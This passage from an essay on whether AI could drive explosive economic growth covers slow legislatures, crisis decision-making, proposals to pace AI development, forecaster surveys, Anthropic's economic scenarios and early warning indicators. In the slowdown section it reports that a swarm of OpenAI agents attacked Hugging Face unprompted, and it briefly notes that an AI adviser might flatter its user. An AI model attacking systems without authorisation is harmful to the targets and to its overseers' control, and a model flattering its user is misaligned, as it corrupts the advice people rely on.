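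The slow pace of American law on AI has the same mixture of causes. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also contrasts the "incremental pace of legislating" with the pace of AI. But Congress can move fast when its members agree. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief law worth 2.2 trillion dollars two weeks after the president declared an emergency. On AI they don't agree, and a faster legislature would not have fixed that. In September, Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) called a consensus on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year".

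Slow rules can also hold back growth. If every power line took 17 years, the economy could hardly grow by 30 percent a year, which is Clancy's point about bottlenecks. The danger that growth will outpace the rules is greatest in work that needs no permission, such as writing software, designing weapons in secret, or building factories in whichever country regulates them least.

### Leaders short of time

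In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles under different time limits. With 25 seconds, people mostly did the same things faster. With 15 seconds, they also skipped information and used simpler rules, such as looking only at the most important feature. In computer simulations with a tight time limit, such rules did better than a thorough method that ran out of time halfway. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2006 that players of a guessing game earned more when they had longer to think. But when players were already short of time, rewarding speed made them quicker without making their choices worse.

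These tasks have fixed rules and right answers. The decisions that matter here are closer to those in Ole Holsti's 1965 study of documents that European leaders wrote in the summer of 1914. As war approached, the leaders mentioned the shortage of time more often and thought more about the next few days than about the distant future. They came to believe that they had few choices left while their enemies still had many. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and a week later Germany gave Russia 12 hours. But Holsti studied a crisis that ended in war, and leaders may think the same way in crises that end without one.

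In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer recorded the plane climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending. Five years earlier, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had a few minutes to judge a warning that American missiles were on their way. He rightly decided it was a false alarm, partly because the warning showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to use more.

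Explosive growth could make crises harder to handle by making them more frequent, even if each lasted as long as before. When Forethought compresses the century after 1925 into a decade, more than one nuclear close call happens every year on average. If each lasted 13 days, as the Cuban missile crisis did, leaders would spend about two weeks of every year in a nuclear crisis. This estimate is probably too high, since many close calls were false alarms that lasted minutes. Nobody knows whether faster technological progress would bring more of them. Still, a cabinet has limited time each week, and it would also have to deal with trade disputes, epidemics and elections.

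Institutions can act faster when the question is simple and the rules for answering it already exist. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and about two and a half hours later 190 members of the National Assembly voted unanimously to end it. The constitution already set out what they could do, and writing one would have taken them much longer.

### Advice from machines

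The usual reply is that AI would speed up deliberation along with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of Forethought, take this reply seriously and describe systems that check claims during a debate and forecasters that earn trust through a public record. They also imagine AI negotiators that could share two countries' secrets, reach a deal, report only the deal, and erase the rest. Some early evidence suggests that talking to a machine can change people's minds. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

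Good advice helps only if people take it, and the *Vincennes* crew did not act on the correct reading available to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect officials to adopt AI advisers late, because of secrecy and purchasing rules and because politicians tend to choose advisers for their loyalty. An AI adviser might also flatter the politician who uses it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that companies could soon be run largely by AI while governments still worried about privacy and legitimacy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill thought this might give politicians more working time, but nowhere near enough, and agreed that they would probably be slow to approve it.

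Even if AI had cut the time spent drafting and negotiating the AI Act to nothing, companies and standards bodies would still have had 40 months between the law taking force and its duties for high-risk systems applying. At 30 percent annual growth, output would rise 2.4-fold in that time. AI could shorten this stage too, but probably not to zero, since staff have to learn new procedures and inspectors have to visit.

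MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait for better machines. There would be little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI could soon find much faster. But they argue that people have to settle some matters beforehand:

- How to stop a small group from using AI to seize control of a country or a company. Once the group has succeeded, it also controls the machines that might have undone the seizure.
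- What the early rules should be on autonomous weapons and on owning resources in space, because such rules tend to last. They note that the last major agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- Who will hold office when AI becomes very powerful. Terms last for years, and leaders will still rely partly on what they learned before the change began.
- How rival countries would share the gains. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but whichever had already won would have no reason to sign.

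The last item is the cleverest and the hardest to act on. The winner could break its promise to share, and the loser would be too weak to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very difficult, and they hope AI can help. Their case is stronger for preventing seizures of power and setting rules early, because people can do both now without trusting a rival to keep its word.

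### Benefiting without keeping up

People don't have to follow every change to gain from it. Hardly anyone who takes an antibiotic could explain how it works. In March 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, and within about four years some 70 percent of Kenyan households used it. The central bank had allowed the launch by sending a letter saying it did not object. Kenya issued full regulations for payment services only in 2014, and M-Pesa had done a lot of good by then.

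This reply works well for things people can choose to buy, as a Kenyan who distrusted M-Pesa could keep using cash. Nobody can opt out in the same way from an engineered disease, a neighbour's new weapon or a machine that does their job for less. Even M-Pesa's users relied on engineers and on a central bank that understood roughly what it was permitting. Faster growth would put most of its strain on these few people, so whether regulators keep up matters more than whether everyone does.

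### The calls to slow down

Societies could also choose a slower pace. Forethought describes three ways to spread a burst of AI progress over a longer period. A country with a long lead could use part of it to proceed more cautiously. Regulators could require tests before release, though rules in one country alone might only help the others. The third way is to speed up software research now, which would leave fewer easy gains for later, so progress would start earlier and peak at a lower rate.

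In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI, warn that AI may improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing that improvement, but they don't ask for a pause. One of them, Stephanie Chan of Google, added that AI "may end up progressing far more quickly than societies and states can adapt". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly spoke of giving society time to "harden" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

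Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023, when nobody could have done much with the extra time, but that an extra year or two now, spent on making AI safe, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

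In November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has delayed one training run by at least six weeks and is trying out a 14-day waiting period.

Critics who want stronger measures estimate that these would gain little time. Lifland (2026), who thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, with China's agreement, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland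 stresses that these figures are very uncertain. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Even a five-month delay is about a sixteenth of the time the AI Act needs to get from proposal to enforceable duties for high-risk systems. Delays this short might give engineers time to repair a fault but would do little for legislatures. In his essay, Amodei writes mostly about the engineers and mentions time for public deliberation in one sentence, as a further benefit.

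These statements deserve some weight as evidence of how fast AI is moving, because the signatories see models months before the public does. They are weaker evidence about everything else. None of them contains a forecast of 30 percent growth, and researchers who build AI have no special knowledge of how quickly parliaments or workers adapt. The signatories are also a self-selected minority of their companies' staff, and they signed for different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

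### The case against slowing

If AI can bring cures forward, each year of delay also means more deaths from diseases that could have been cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anyone who expects AI to produce decades of medical progress in a few years has to take those deaths seriously.

Smaller companies have a different fear. David Bellamy, a scientist at a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute is about six months behind the leaders. He argues that whoever has the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that they illegally agreed to slow down, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). The objection is sound against a freeze on everyone but much weaker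 against a waiting period for only the most capable models, since the companies behind could then catch up. However, the leaders would help write the rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The most influential argument in Washington is about China. President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's first essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and protect American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Each side says that slowing down would help the other. Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry and wants the two governments to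 negotiate a freeze on new models until they are sure they can control them.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major AI safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident. Past disasters have led governments to act, as the Minamata mercury poisoning did in Japan. But waiting for a disaster means that people are harmed first, and it works only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from.

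## What forecasters expect and what early signs would look like

Some forecasters give an unconditional probability of explosive growth, while others assume that a certain kind of AI already exists. In his 2021 summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave an unconditional probability of at least 10 percent that advanced AI will drive explosive growth this century. In their 2023 debate, Besiroglu gave 65 percent and Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent, both assuming AI that can do most of what people do.

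To compare the conditional figures with Davidson's, we have to multiply them by the chance that such AI arrives. He mentions two estimates for human-level AI by 2100, about 20 percent from his own earlier report and 80 percent from Cotra's. Besiroglu's overall figure would be 13 percent with the lower estimate and 52 percent with the higher one, and Clancy's would be about 3 percent and 12 percent. Davidson's 10 percent is therefore close to Besiroglu's figure if human-level AI is unlikely this century, and close to Clancy's if it is likely. Both arrival estimates are older than ChatGPT, and 20 percent now looks low.

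Besiroglu has also given a lower number. In their review of the arguments, he and Erdil put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent, if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed.

People who agree that AI could transform the economy can still disagree by decades about when. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* is a conversation between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers there. According to an unofficial digest, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial growth, and Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil's estimate shows that a forecaster can assign a high conditional probability to a boom without expecting one soon.

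### What economists and forecasters told a survey

The most detailed survey on the subject comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents, who took eight hours on average, forecast American growth, employment and inequality, first in general and then under three assumptions about what AI could do by 2030.

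In the "rapid" scenario, research that now takes years takes AI months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of average American growth over the five years before each date. It groups the company staff and policy researchers together as AI experts.

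| | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI advances rapidly | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

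No group's median forecast for annual growth comes near 10 percent, let alone 30. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist put only a one in ten chance on growth above 7 percent in the late 2040s. The typical AI expert put the same chance on growth above 9.3 percent.

Karger and colleagues report that economists who expected little change mostly pointed to slow adoption. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Some doubted that double-digit growth could last in a developed economy because it never has, and a few thought growth might suffer if many people stopped working. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, though some wondered whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, or whether the United States would still exist.

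The survey also broke down the variation in experts' forecasts of growth in 2050. Disagreement about what would happen within a given AI scenario accounts for 26 percent of it, and disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is accounts for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest is each expert's own uncertainty. The 0.3 percent figure is so small largely because, in the median forecasts, even extraordinary AI adds only about one percentage point to growth.

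These results have three limitations. About 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey. The published distributions cap every forecast at 10 percent, so they can't show how many people expected 15 or 30 percent. And the questions concern the United States, whereas explosive growth refers to the whole world.

The survey is strong evidence of what economists believe but weaker evidence of what would happen in the rapid scenario, because nobody has experience with such machines and the main argument against fast growth is the lack of a precedent.

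### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September 2026, models the American economy up to 2030 without assigning probabilities. It treats the economy as a large collection of tasks and lets AI take part in a growing share of the ones people do now. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the model, also ran simulations with Tonetti in which weak links hold back growth for decades.

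Three numbers do most of the work: the share of labour's tasks that AI can affect, the share of those that firms actually use it for, and the saving each time they do. In the extreme case AI can affect half the tasks, and firms use it for 60 percent of those, so AI does 30 percent of labour's tasks by 2030. Each becomes a little over twice as productive, a gain of 0.8 in logarithms. Since labour earns 60 percent of income, total factor productivity rises by about

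0.6 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.144

or 13.4 percent in the exact solution. The capital stock also ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been, because machines now do work that people used to do. Together these make output 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks done with AI | 0 percent | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
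| GDP growth per year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Growth of total factor productivity per year | 1.0 percent | 1.2 percent | 2.3 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 60 percent | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The figures are for the start of 2030, and the growth rates cover the previous twelve months, so the year of 15 percent growth is 2029. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the model, describes this as an economy that doubles every 4.5 years. That assumes continuous compounding, because the model measures growth as the change in the logarithm of output, which is 0.154 for 2029 (ln 2 / 0.154 = 4.5). In ordinary yearly terms, the economy grows by 16.6 percent that year. Most readers will take the page to mean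 growth of exactly 15 percent a year, which doubles an economy in almost five years.

Even the extreme case is far from explosive growth in the world economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 16.6 percent and the rest of the world by 3 percent, world output would grow by about 6.4 percent.

The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out advances in robotics. In the model, AI research also adds very little. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been, because AI raises research spending only in proportion to GDP and the extra ideas take decades to build up. New ideas also don't make AI better at its tasks, and any self-improvement by AI is already included in the assumed productivity gains. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound, and several outside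 economists who read a draft told Anthropic that it might be too small. Korinek also co-authored the model in which automating software research and a little other research leads to a growth singularity within six years. The results differ so much because only that second model includes the feedback from new ideas to better AI.

In Anthropic's middle scenario, the substantial case, growth averages about 3.7 percent a year over the five years to 2030. In the extreme case it averages nearly 8 percent. The economists surveyed expect 3.3 percent if AI advances rapidly, which is slightly below the substantial case, where AI does only 12 percent of labour's tasks.

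Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults, but asked them about AI instead of growth. They estimated when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how much people would use it. When the model is run on each person's answers, the median growth rate for 2030 is 5.3 percent. About one person in ten gave answers consistent with the extreme case. Members of the public in Karger's survey, who were asked directly about growth, gave an average of 2.4 percent a year for the five years to 2030. Part of the gap exists because growth in the model's final year is higher than its five-year average. The rest suggests that people don't connect their expectations of AI with their expectations of the economy, or that the model links the two too closely.

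### What company leaders predicted

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted in December 2025 that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months, and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. The deadline for the first prediction, between December 2026 and June 2027, has not passed, but by September 2026 his own guess for growth was about 4 percent.

In 2025, the last full year on record, the American economy grew by a little over 2 percent and the world economy by a little over 3, both ordinary rates. American growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, including the recovery from the pandemic, and would have to more than quadruple to reach 10 percent by the middle of 2027. Nothing like that has happened in a large rich economy in peacetime, except briefly after a collapse.

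Other leaders have talked more about jobs than about output. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. In his company's most extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by 2030, near the bottom of his range. The typical economist in Karger's survey expected 5 percent in 2030, and 6 percent if AI advanced rapidly.

Leaders of AI companies gain when investors expect a boom, which is a reason to discount their forecasts. Musk's revision is what one would expect if he was right that AI was improving quickly but wrong about how soon this would affect output.

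### Tasks done without people

In Anthropic's model, GDP diverges between the scenarios almost entirely after 2027, so someone watching only GDP would learn little before then about which scenario is unfolding. The share of work that AI does should differ between them sooner.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of labour's tasks and that firms use it in about a tenth of those cases, so AI takes part in about 1.4 percent of tasks. In about half of the use on Anthropic's chat site, and three quarters of the use through its programming interface, people appear to hand over the whole task. AI therefore does perhaps 1 percent of the work on its own.

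Extending the model's growth curves by one year gives about 1.9 percent of tasks by mid-2027 in the modest case, 2.8 percent in the substantial case and 4.5 percent in the extreme case. A threefold rise in a year would be hard to miss even with measurements this rough. The estimate relies on how people use Claude, Anthropic's own model, and on a government survey of firms. It counts AI that only assists at half weight.

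Karger and colleagues asked economists about two similar measures. AI assisted with about 3 percent of American work hours in 2024, and economists expect 10 percent in 2030, or 24 percent if AI advances rapidly. AI used about 1 percent of American electricity in 2024, and they expect 4 percent, or 7.4 percent if it advances rapidly. Electricity use is harder to fake or misreport than AI-assisted work hours, but it includes training new models, which produces nothing for customers until the models are in use.

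### Investment as a share of output

An economy of machine workers has to build the machines first, so a surge in investment would be an early sign. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent 448 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate, or about 1.5 percent of American output. The first four planned to spend about 725 billion dollars in 2026. Both sums are far below the 15 to 25 percent of world output that would be the optimal investment in GATE, Epoch AI's simulation.

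They are also small compared with what Anthropic's scenarios require. The model assumes the capital stock is normally worth about three and a half years of output, which would be about 117 trillion dollars in 2030. In the extreme case the stock is 56 percent larger, or about 66 trillion dollars of extra capital. Spread over the three and a half years from mid-2026, that is about 19 trillion a year, while the whole American economy now produces a little over 30 trillion a year. The substantial case requires about 4.6 trillion a year and the modest case about 0.8 trillion.

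The big companies' planned spending for 2026 is therefore roughly what the modest case requires. The comparison is crude because some of the spending replaces worn-out chips or builds data centres abroad, other firms invest too, and the figure covers only one year when spending is rising fast. But the extreme case would require investment to grow many times over by 2028, and builders, chipmakers and lenders would notice long before statisticians published a growth rate of 15 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital is more responsive than historical saving would justify, reasoning that investors around the world would pay for the chips. If it were only a third as responsive, output in the extreme case would be 21 percent higher instead of 32, and the average wage would fall.

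### Long-term interest rates

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed watching real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them far richer in ten years, or to kill them, should save less and borrow more, which drives rates up. Because rates on thirty-year government bonds were low, the economists concluded that investors didn't expect AI to do either for decades.

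The standard formula behind the argument is

*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *θ* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31.

The effect on interest rates is much smaller when people think explosive growth is merely possible. Ordinary growth multiplies consumption by 1.8 over thirty years. If growth is 30 percent in ten of those years, consumption rises twentyfold, and the payment from a thirty-year bond is worth about an eleventh as much to its owner as it would be under ordinary growth. A 10 percent chance of this lowers the bond's price by about 9 percent, which raises its interest rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A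 65 percent chance raises the rate by about 3 points, and certainty raises it by more than 8.

In late 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5 percent. The yield would probably be higher if investors were nearly sure of explosive growth by the 2050s, but the effect of a 10 percent chance, like Davidson's estimate, would be too small to distinguish from the other things that move interest rates. The yield was negative in 2021 and has since risen almost as much as a 65 percent chance of explosive growth would raise it, but most of that rise came when central banks raised rates to fight inflation.

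Rates might also stay low even when people expect explosive growth. Someone who expects AI to take their job, and the gains to go to shareholders, might save more, which would hold rates down. And investors can be wrong. Rates on long bonds are still worth watching, because a jump of several percentage points without rising inflation or a change in central bank policy would be hard to explain unless investors expected much faster growth.

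### Faster research, and growth outside AI

Anthropic thinks its extreme case would probably require AI that improves itself. The best public measure of progress towards that may be METR's doubling time for the length of task AI can complete, which was 89 days in January 2026. This sign has moved furthest, and it supports those who expect rapid AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about the economy, because the economists in the survey expected modest growth even with AI that could do research by itself.

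The measure to watch for research in general is total factor productivity. American productivity growth averaged about 1 percent a year over the five years to 2025. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised growth by roughly 0.65 percentage points. An increase of that size would show that AI mattered, but only a rise to 5 percent or more would suggest that invention as a whole had sped up greatly. Even that could come from firms adopting existing AI more widely, as in Anthropic's extreme case.

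Growth outside AI investment would help show whether AI is raising output across the economy, since GDP counts a new data centre whether or not anyone uses it. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that spending on computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, while the rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. This breakdown of GDP overstates AI's contribution, because much of the equipment was imported and imports are subtracted from GDP, but it shows why total growth can mislead. If AI were raising productivity widely, hospitals, shops and builders would be producing more too.

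### What 5, 10 and 15 percent would tell us

American output grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973 and by 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. A single year at 5 percent would mean little, since the economy grew faster than that in 2021 after shrinking in 2020. Several years in a row would mean more if most of the growth came from outside data centres, though growth also averaged over 5 percent for a few years in the 1960s, when the population was growing faster. Several years at 5 percent now would match Anthropic's substantial case and exceed the typical economist's forecast for rapid AI, but would still be within the range that economists thought possible. It would not show whether weak links or machine labour matter more. Growth of 5 percent would be less remarkable for the world economy, which grew by about 6 percent a year around 1965.

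Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in February 2025 that the real benchmark for AI was the world growing at 10 percent. No economy at the technological frontier has sustained that rate. If the United States did so for three or four years, the survey's economists and most of the AI experts would have underestimated how much AI can add. The idea of weak links would still be consistent with the evidence, since Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation approaches 10 percent by 2040 even though every task is essential. Growth of 10 percent in GWP would be stronger evidence than the same rate in one country, because a single country can grow quickly by catching up with richer ones or exporting oil, and the whole world can't.

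At 15 percent annual growth, output would quadruple in ten years, and the world would be about halfway to the explosive threshold. Growth that fast would not necessarily mean that the ideas feedback loop had started again. Anthropic's extreme case reaches 15 percent by spreading AI across office work, while research hardly speeds up. Cognitive jobs account for about 62 percent of labour's tasks in the model, and AI is already doing nearly half of that work by 2030. The spread would have to slow down once little office work was left. To tell a feedback loop from the spread of AI across office work, one would need to see how growth changed next and whether robots were taking over physical work by then.
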